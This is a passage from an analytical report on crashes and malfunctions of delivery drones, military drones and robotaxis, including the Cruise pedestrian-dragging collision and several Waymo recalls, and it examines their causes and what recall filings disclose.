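Rain can make this calculation wrong. Suppose it rains during 1 landing in 20, and each sensor is wrong in 20 per cent of rainy landings but never in dry weather. Each sensor is still wrong in 1 landing out of 100 overall. In the rain, however, the vote fails with probability 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 0.104. Since it rains during 5 per cent of landings, the overall probability of failure is 0.05 × 0.104 = 0.0052, or about 1 in 190. In the worst case, rain that causes an error in one sensor causes errors in all of them, and the vote is no better than a single sensor.

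| How errors arise | One sensor wrong | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| Only in rain (1 landing in 20), where each sensor errs 20% of the time | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 190 |
| Only in heavy rain (1 landing in 100), where all sensors err | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

These figures are illustrative because Amazon has not published error rates for its sensors, but they show why different kinds of sensor protect better than several copies of one kind. Rain could make three lidars fail at once, but it does not push in a metal prong. The MK27's sensors were still not fully independent, because the same mud or ice could jam both prongs. Having more sensors, or more kinds of sensor, also doesn't help if an update corrupts the program that counts their votes.

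The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. If independent faults brought down one flight in a thousand, the chance of two given flights both crashing would be one in a million. Two identical crashes four minutes apart therefore suggested a shared cause even before anyone checked the logs.

### Backups that depend on the part that failed

A Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, registered a landing in mid-air before the MK30 did. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) covers a military inquiry into its loss. The drone's software used altitude and acceleration to determine whether it had touched down. Acceleration alone is weak evidence of a landing, because an accelerometer gives the same reading in steady flight as on the ground. The Watchkeeper also had a nosewheel switch that could have contradicted the software, but the landing logic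 did not use it. The switch only stopped the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground. The head of the Defence Safety Authority warned that the flawed logic still carried an "undefined safety risk" unless someone could rule out other conditions that would trigger a false landing signal.

In another British crash, an outdated instruction had the same effect as a false altitude. *UAS PW Orca* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes an electric drone that took off on its sixth flight in a row while the safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range of that controller, a software bug let the old setting take effect. The motors lost power, and the drone stalled and fell 60 m. The same event disabled its emergency parachute.

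AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports a similar weakness in navigation. A module under test handled both visual navigation and the switch to alternatives such as GPS, so when it failed, the drone could not switch. The ground operator confirmed that the drone had not strayed over a populated area and deliberately ended the flight. The operator's investigation found that the module was faulty but could not determine whether the fault was in the hardware or the software.

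### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 delivery drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, has the factual report on the second drone.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from the rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
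| 09:49 | The crane operator feels the first drone hit |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs from the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane, which is no longer moving |

Amazon's crews normally scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that went up half an hour after the first scan could stand in a flight path for hours before the next one. The operation relied for too long on an observation that the air was clear, whereas the robot in the car park example discarded its record of a closed barrier too soon.

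The second drone left about seven minutes after the first collision. The factual report does not record whether Amazon's staff or software had detected by then that the first drone was missing. If they had, a rule that closes a route as soon as a drone disappears on it would have kept the second drone on the ground; otherwise, the rule would have taken effect too late. Each drone collided only once, so the repetition was at least partly a dispatch problem.

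It is less clear why neither drone avoided the crane. The planned route was at about 200 feet. The operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone's track shows a drop from about 200 feet to about 60 feet in the last four seconds. Its last recorded position was 160 feet past the crane, which suggests that at least part of this drop followed the impact. But if the estimated collision height is right, the drone was already below its planned altitude when it hit the crane. FLYING also considers it unclear whether the descent began before the impact. The factual report gives no probable cause, so it is an inference that the drones failed to detect the crane.

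Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes, completed an internal review and planned to resume the following day. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". The timeline supports that argument for the scans and launches, but it doesn't establish a fault in the drones' sensors.

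### Emergency landings that made things worse

A fallback manoeuvre can cause a crash even when the drone recognises a threat correctly. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's "safe contingent landing", an automatic emergency landing, at Pendleton. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes the test, and a blog reprints it in full as Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025). Staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered over it, an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart.

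The drone came to rest on the ground beside the cart. It then made an unplanned take-off, started to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure to keep clear of an obstacle, followed by a loss of control. That explains the first collision better than the second take-off. The software may have returned to the climb that normally follows a delivery, which would mean it was pursuing the wrong goal, or the collision may have damaged something that the controls relied on. The published findings do not establish which explanation is correct. They list "Aircraft control - Pilot" among the issues, although that category was designed for aircraft with a person at the controls.

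According to RecallCheck's *BELL HELICOPTER TEXTRON INC APT70*, a Bell APT70 drone was returning from a test flight in Texas in March 2023 and slowing to a hover when its computer registered low battery voltage. It started an emergency landing on the spot. The operator on the ground tried to override the command, but the system rejected the attempt. The NTSB attributed the crash to a loss of control "due to software limitations" and named an overly restrictive voltage limit as a contributing factor.

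A strict limit can be a problem at this stage of a flight. Hovering takes more power than flying on wings, and a battery's voltage dips under heavy load, so the reading can fall below the limit while the battery still has usable charge. Confirming whether that happened to the APT70 would require its battery data, but the finding shows that a limit meant to protect the aircraft helped to bring it down. A lower limit would make such false alarms rarer but leave less energy for a landing when the battery really is running out.

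### A battery without enough charge

Some drones crash without any wrong estimate or instruction from their software. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023) records the crash of an Amazon MK27-2 in November 2023. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's use of an insufficiently charged battery, which led to a total loss of engine power.

This crash could have looked much like those of December 2024 to a person on the ground, because in each case the propellers lost power and the drone fell, but the repairs are very different. A better landing check could help prevent the December 2024 crashes, where the MK30's altitude reading was wrong, but not the 2023 crash, where the battery was low. A preflight check that refuses take-off below a safe charge would address the 2023 crash, although the NTSB did not give the lack of one as the cause.

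### Which crashes get an investigation

Investigators can use flight data to tell apart causes that look alike from the ground, including human ones. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises an NTSB report from September 2026 on a light show in which a drone badly injured a seven-year-old boy. Investigators found that the flight area was 59 feet out of place, closer to the spectators, and that the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary before take-off. The drone reached a height of about 138 feet, and its final recorded speed was about 45 mph. Investigators also found that the pilot had continued the show after losing control of 43 drones. The flight data could not show the pilot's reasoning, but investigators learned from interviews that the pilot thought stepping in during the malfunction could have created further hazards. The pilot later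 acknowledged that another five to ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference. The company, Sky Elements, accepted the findings.

Many lesser crashes are never investigated this way, because the NTSB's duty covers only accidents that meet a set definition. The guide to the FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report*, a form for reporting drone problems, follows the NTSB's definition as amended in 2022, which requires a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to an aircraft that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. A drone that behaves wrongly but breaks only a propeller may not meet that definition.

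On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed out of a customer's garden after a delivery. It then made a safe contingent landing, and Amazon reported the event itself. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. In February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) relays only a company statement, which reported no injuries and "minimal damage" to the building but gave no cause.

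A year after Waco, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the cable knocked off a propeller and that the drone crashed onto a neighbour's garage. The customer said that it "went crazy" and compared it to a sick bird, but a drone that has lost a propeller will wobble for purely mechanical reasons. More usefully, he said he saw that the drone was under a wire before it began to climb.

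In both cases the drone reached its drop point safely, then hit a cable on the way up. It may have failed to detect a thin wire, drifted sideways during the delivery, or climbed without rechecking that the air above it was clear. The flight data could show which. The FAA has opened an investigation into the Michigan crash, but the NTSB had not decided whether to open one when Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) reported on the crash three days later.

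## Investigations and recall filings on driverless cars

When a company decides that its driverless cars have a safety defect, it sends NHTSA a recall filing called a Part 573 report. The filing describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the repair, which is usually an over-the-air software update. It may be only four pages long and leave the cause unexplained. There is a much fuller record of one collision, in which a robotaxi run by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

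### The Cruise collision, second by second

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their findings into one timeline. The investigators had ties to the company. Smith (2024), in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Exponent's published analysis also has redactions, but many of its findings count against Cruise, which makes them easier to trust.

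At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane. A Nissan with a human driver was beside it, in the lane nearer the centre of the road. The light turned green and both cars set off. On the far side of the junction, a woman started to cross against the pedestrian signal. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
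|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; its speed is about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; its speed is 18.4 mph |
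| −0.25 | The software orders steering and braking at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
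| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan's driver, who fled, had not hit the woman first. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true but argues that a driverless car must be able to respond to other people's mistakes. At 4.8 seconds before the woman reached the robotaxi's bumper, its own predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but its software did not account for that possibility.

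The robotaxi also had a later chance to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a steady deceleration of just over half the acceleration of gravity, which is hard braking but possible for a car. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Instead, the robotaxi sped up slightly for another half second. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect software to track a pedestrian through such an event. That may be fair for the moment when she was on the Nissan, but it does not explain why the robotaxi responded slowly once she was in its lane.

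Exponent's detailed timeline shows that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan only until two seconds before the impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) could give a different impression, because it relays Exponent's finding that the robotaxi detected, classified and tracked both accurately.

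### Pulling over after the wrong kind of collision

The robotaxi ran the woman over and stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that a fallback manoeuvre aims for.

Pulling over is sensible after many side impacts. If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door on a busy road and the way to the kerb is clear, moving out of traffic prevents a third driver from running into the stopped robotaxi. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, however, the person may be lying under the car, and any movement can injure them further.

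The software misclassified the impact because it relied on where it had tracked the object just before contact, when the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent attributed the car's second movement to three errors. The software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car involved in the impact, and the car's own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains the last error. The software did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where pulling over was less useful than it would have been from the middle of the road.

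A rule can allow for the chance that a classification is wrong. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm that dragging them would do, and W the harm that pulling over would prevent if nobody is there. Pulling over is the better choice only if

p × D < (1 − p) × W

If, for illustration, D is 1,000 times W, then p has to be below about 0.1 per cent. But three seconds earlier, the car's camera had captured the Nissan hitting a pedestrian in the next lane, so the probability could hardly have been that low.

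The software did not use that history. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" the pedestrian: it braked because something unidentified occupied the road ahead, and after the impact it no longer operated as if a pedestrian were nearby. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

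The dragging ended when her legs made a wheel slip and a check on the car's own movement detected it. The software then slowed the car to a stop, still without registering a person. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the usual sense, so this was another case in which the parts worked as designed but the design did not cover the situation.

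Remote assistance came too late to prevent the dragging. Contractors in Arizona had video and sound within five seconds of the impact, and they could see the woman on the bonnet in a delayed recording, but the car was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. A stopped car does block the road, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. Here, though, a few seconds would have been enough to connect the contractors. If the connection had failed, the car would have needed a rule for how long to wait and whom to call.

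Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". According to NHTSA, Cruise specified that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Cruise Llc* records that the company updated its supervised test cars over the air and committed to repairing its driverless cars before they returned to service. The filing gives the cause only as "NR". It describes what the car did wrong, but the lidar's blocked view and the error about the lane are public only because of Exponent's analysis.

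The public did not know at first that the Cruise car had moved again after stopping and dragged the pedestrian. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. An account that ended at the first stop would have included the hit-and-run and the car's late braking, but not the wrong fallback manoeuvre, which took place in the next seven seconds.

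### An officer disappears from view

A car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, also lost sight of a person before a collision. Waymo's recall 26E087, filed in November 2026, covers junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the incident, based on the filing. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the line after an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

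A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA that month probably describes the same collision, although the public version redacts the day. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the crash in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. An officer had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided. Both needed a tow, and nobody reported an injury. According to the narrative, police were directing traffic, and the Waymo stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared". The narrative omits the officer's signal to the Waymo and the blocked view. A reader who saw only the crash report could take this for a simple failure to give way.

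A traffic light stays red for as long as drivers must wait, so a car can act on what its camera detects at the moment. But an officer may raise a hand for one second and expect drivers to wait for the next minute. Software that responds only to the visible signal, without storing the instruction, may start the car moving too early.

| Event | Software follows the visible signal | Software stores the instruction |
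|---|---|---|
| Officer signals "stop" | The car stops | The car stops and records "hold" |
| A lorry hides the officer | The car may go if the junction looks clear | The car stays |
| Officer waves the car on | The car goes | The software clears "hold" and the car goes |
| Officer leaves the junction | The car may go | The car stays until another rule releases it |

A short timer is a poor substitute for storing an officer's instruction to stop. A lorry 16 m long that crosses at 5 m/s blocks the car's view of the officer for 3.2 seconds, and a queue of traffic can block it for much longer. If the timer runs out first, the car is free to move while the officer is still signalling it to stop. But without any timer, the car could keep waiting for hours after the officer has left.

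One solution is for the software to treat a blocked view differently from an empty space. If a lorry is in the way, the software has no new information about the officer and should keep the instruction. If the camera has a clear view of where the officer stood, and nobody has been there for some time, the instruction has probably lapsed. The car could then look for other officers, check whether the traffic lights are working and ask remote assistance before it moves. The car park robot had the same problem when it deleted a barrier from its map because the barrier was out of view.

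Storing an instruction also makes a misreading last longer. The officer may have been signalling to the next lane, or the person directing traffic might not be an officer, a possibility Hogan raises in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car that reacts only to what it sees can correct such an error quickly, but one that stores the instruction needs a way to reconsider it.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* infers that the car "apparently forgot" the instruction. This fits the sequence well, but the software might instead have stored the instruction and then overridden it because the junction appeared clear. Engineers could tell these explanations apart by replaying the approach in simulation, first with the officer in view throughout and then with the officer hidden for different lengths of time. If the car moved off even with the officer in view, memory would not be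 the main problem.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the rollout finished on 6 November, 182 days after the collision. In the meantime, Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

An earlier recall shows that a car can also stop correctly and then drive on too soon, without losing sight of anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on before the buses turned off their flashing lights or retracted their stop arms. Waymo reported that all the affected cars had received new software. However, on 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed a school bus that was loading children in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped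 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo gave for deploying the remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its software twice in 2026 because cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events and mentions others without giving a number.

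According to the filing, in six of the 13 events the software did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and the cars drove past them into planned construction zones. One of these events was on 11 April and five were on 19 April. The other seven were on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. This wording does not establish how many of the seven cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway, and the filing's separate entry for the cause is blank.

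Better detection would help software that misses the cones, but not software that detects them and gives them too little weight. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 40 to staying close behind a braking lorry and 30 to crossing a line of cones. It will cross the cones even though it has recognised them correctly. Once the car is in the closed lane, leaving would mean crossing the cones again for another 30. The lane is also empty, which usually improves a lane's score. The plan with the lowest penalty is then to keep driving in the closed lane, even after the lorry has gone. These penalties are invented, but they show how a reasonable evasive move could lead a car to pursue the wrong goal.

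A car about to hit a stopped vehicle may have good reason to swerve through the cones, so making them impossible to cross would be too strict. After crossing them, the car should slow down at once, treat the lane as closed and get help to leave it.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both faults. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and made remote assistance better able to help any that entered. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car that could operate without a driver by 29 June.

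The incidents recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the filing for recall 26E086, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. This recall covered 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo said none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Its public description says a car may "enter and continue driving" in a closed freeway lane, but doesn't make clear whether the software failed to detect the closures or gave something else priority over them.

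The June update therefore did not end the problem, but the counts are not enough to tell whether it helped. The 13 listed events in spring fell within 38 days and the 11 in autumn within 40. These rates are similar, but the fleet had grown by autumn, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the June filing left some events uncounted. The later recall may also use a broader category, since a lane can be closed for reasons other than construction. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven and closures encountered in each period.

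Several cars with the same software can repeat a mistake even if none of them is in a loop. Seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes on the same day in May, much as two drones hit the same crane in Arizona. The filing does not give the times of the entries, so it does not show whether closing the route after the first one would have kept the other cars out.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the agency cited three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder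 before police blocked it. The software may have treated the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. The video shows only the attempt to pass, but the car's logs could show whether this explanation is correct.

Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States on 18 November and filed both recalls the next day. It described the recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. As of 30 November, it had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault, and its cars were operating only on other roads.

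### Flood water that the car detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the flooding recall of May 2026, describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway.

Slowing down helps in a puddle because it gives the tyres more grip and throws up less water, but deep water is still dangerous at low speed. A sensor that measures the surface may not reveal the depth, so a car that cannot rule out deep water needs to stop before it reaches the edge. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways". Its designers may have wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic, where another driver could hit the car from behind, but the filing does not explain the choice and leaves the entry for the cause blank.

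The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. The restrictions can prevent many such incidents, but they depend on predicting where the water will be. A car that met an unexpected flood on a permitted road would still respond as before.

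### What recall filings disclose and omit

Manufacturers write their own recall filings, but these give more detail than most press statements. Waymo's June filing on closed lanes covers dates, places, the number of cars, the company's internal meetings and the main software changes. Waymo amended it on 2 July, so the NHTSA copy of 17 June is an earlier version.

Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect because they all ran affected software. The figure is not a count of cars that drove into construction zones. Waymo owns the cars and can update or restrict the whole fleet remotely, so they don't have to leave the road for a repair.

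The filings omit information needed to explain the failures. None of the three filings on the Cruise pull-over, the flood and the June lane closures gives a cause in the entry for it. The two Waymo filings also contain no sensor recordings, miles driven or test results for the remedy. With those, an outsider could check whether the software had detected the cones on 18 May, how often cars met a closure without entering it, and whether the June update changed the behaviour in the same situations. The flood filing also lists a ban on certain roads as an interim remedy, although the software may still make the same decision at the water's edge.

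Waymo argues that its overall record is much better than that of human drivers. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the company's June 2026 figures of more than 170 million autonomous miles and a thirteenfold reduction (about 92 per cent) in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers. Rivers cites a later company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Both reductions come from Waymo's own comparisons of crash rates, which depend on the human drivers, roads and types of crash used as the benchmark.

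All of Waymo's failures described here are compatible with a low rate of serious crashes. The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions, so they add miles but no crashes to the company's record. For road workers, a more relevant figure would be the number of times cars enter closed lanes per freeway mile, compared with the same figure for human drivers.

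## Company explanations of robots and cars that circled, queued or froze

When a driverless car circles a car park or blocks a street without hitting anything, the public explanation is often just a sentence or two from the company's press office. Unlike recall filings, these statements do not have to describe a defect. Some identify the part of the system that failed, and a few are easy to check. Most come without logs, so outsiders have to compare them with what passengers, residents and city staff saw.

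### Three cars that drove in circles

In late 2024, an empty Waymo lapped a roundabout 37 times, according to Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times*. The article gives no duration, cause or company statement, and it is unclear how the loop ended. Waymo's staff cannot steer a car remotely, but they can give it a waypoint, an intermediate place to drive to. A single waypoint outside the roundabout might have ended the loop, but there was no passenger to report it.

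In December 2024, another Waymo circled a car park with Mike Johns, an AI consultant, on his way to Phoenix airport. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that the car made eight circles and that Johns put the delay at five to seven minutes. Over the car's speakers, a support agent told Johns to use his app. The agent was "trying to pull it over" but had no way to control the car. Lake's account does not make clear whether the agent, the app or the car's own software ended the loop. Waymo refunded the ride, but the only hint of a cause was the agent's remark that the car might have a "routing issue". That could mean a wrong destination, an exit missing from the map, or two routes that kept replacing each other.

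*A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a passenger's video of a Tesla that circled a car park in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2025. Traffic cones closed the usual exit. The temporary way out was through the entrance, which the car could reach only by driving against the arrows on the road. Tesla's safety monitor, an employee in the front passenger seat, did nothing, so the passenger, Dan Burkland, called support after the sixth lap. One lap later, a second support agent stopped the car. It then crept forward at one or two miles per hour, and Burkland suspected that someone was steering it remotely. After five or six minutes, it drove on normally with new directions.

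The cones and arrows suggest that two reasonable rules left the Tesla without a permitted way out. That alone does not explain why it kept moving when it could have stopped and asked for help. The car may have restored the closed exit to its map whenever the cones went out of view, as in the obstacle-memory loop, or its planner may still have been searching for another exit. The logs would show which happened, but Dnistran's article includes no explanation from Tesla.

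A lap counter could have shortened all three loops even if nobody knew the cause. Johns's car took roughly 40 to 50 seconds per circle, so an alert on the third pass would have reached staff after about two minutes. The alert should notify a person without stopping the car, because some circling is legitimate, for example when a robotaxi is waiting for a late passenger. Burkland's support agent told him the car seemed to be "failing to make progress", but only after he had called. It is not public whether Tesla's software had already raised an alert.

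### Fleets sent to the same street

In 2021, residents of 15th Avenue in San Francisco saw a steady stream of Waymo test cars drive up their dead-end street, turn round and leave. One resident counted up to 50 on some days. According to Waymo, the city had closed Lake Street, at the end of the block, to through traffic under its Slow Streets programme, so every car that drove up 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn (Crowe, 2021, *Why Waymo's cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*).

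Anyone could verify this by looking at the signs, and Crowe confirms that there was no other way off the block, so the U-turns were correct driving. But the statement does not explain why so many cars entered the street. Crowe asked what Waymo was doing there and had received no answer when the article appeared.

Empty robotaxis did something similar in Atlanta in May 2026. Residents of Battleview Drive, a cul-de-sac, told WSB-TV that they had first noticed the cars about two months earlier. One thought that 50 had come through between six and seven the previous morning, though that count may include repeat visits by the same cars. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes videos showing more than a dozen cars.

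A resident then put a children's safety sign in the road. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in front of it, trying to turn round. At the resident's count of 50 visits an hour, a car arrives every 72 seconds, so a ten-minute blockage would trap about eight cars. Each new arrival also leaves the others less room to turn.

Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". FOX 5 Atlanta's version of the statement adds that Waymo did this with its "fleet partner". A spokesperson also told FOX 5 that cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand. Waymo did not say why the cars had gone to Battleview Drive or how many were involved.

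On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of small wheeled delivery robots blocking the pavement. Coco, the company that runs them, said a "deployment error" had made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station to start the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This places the fault in how Coco sent the robots out, but the error could be a wrong waiting place, a faulty map or a bad software release, and each would need a different repair.

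### How one rule makes a crowd

A rule that works well for one vehicle can work badly for fifty. Suppose an idle robotaxi should wait wherever it expects the most bookings. Place A gets six bookings an hour, B five and C four. A single car correctly goes to A. But if fifty idle cars apply the same rule to the same figures, they all go to A and share six bookings an hour.

To fix this, the software counts the cars already at each place or on their way there. It then divides the place's bookings by the number of cars that would share them, including the new one.

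| Car | Bookings per car at A | At B | At C | Car goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Third | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | C |
| Fourth | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| Fifth | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | B |

The car count has to be current. If dispatch updates it every ten minutes and ten cars become free between updates, all ten go to A. At the next update A looks full, so the next ten go to B, and the cars keep moving around the city as a group. Even with a correct count, dispatch can send too many cars to a quiet street unless the software also accounts for how many the street can hold.

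Routes can crowd cars together in the same way, even when their destinations differ. If a map error makes a cul-de-sac look like the easiest place to turn round, every car that needs to turn nearby will use it. Timing alone can also cause crowding. Ten pavement robots that leave a station at one-minute intervals and drive at 1.5 m/s are spaced 90 m apart. If they all leave or receive a new route at the same time, they reach the first narrow stretch together.

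In August 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park started honking at one another, according to a brief mention in Jalopnik. A car that honks whenever another vehicle comes too close will seldom do so on an ordinary street, but in a car park full of similar cars, each one that parks can set off its neighbours. The number of pairs that can trigger each other rises from one with two cars to up to 190 with 20 cars (20 × 19 / 2), although only cars near each other matter in practice.

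### What a statement can establish without data

A company statement is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, because companies have little reason to admit to failures that never happened. It can also show what the company blames, as when Coco blamed its own deployment. Waymo's account of the San Francisco dead end cleared the company, but it relied on street signs that anyone could inspect.

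The explanation "routing behavior" is much harder to assess. Dispatch may have sent the cars to Battleview Drive to wait, or the cars may have been heading elsewhere and used the street to turn round. A list of the destinations the cars received in one hour would show which was the case, without revealing any of the driving software.

Residents can test Waymo's claim that it has fixed the fault by watching the street. If the cars stop coming, Waymo probably changed something relevant, though demand may also have moved elsewhere. When WSB-TV's crew visited around mid-morning, they saw one Waymo circling, with a person in the driver's seat. This is weak evidence about the fix, because the cars had usually crowded in early in the morning. It would also take a longer record to show that the same rule had not sent the cars to another cul-de-sac.

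### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts at first suspected a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from their remote helpers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered two other explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have mismanaged requests once there were too many for its staff to handle.

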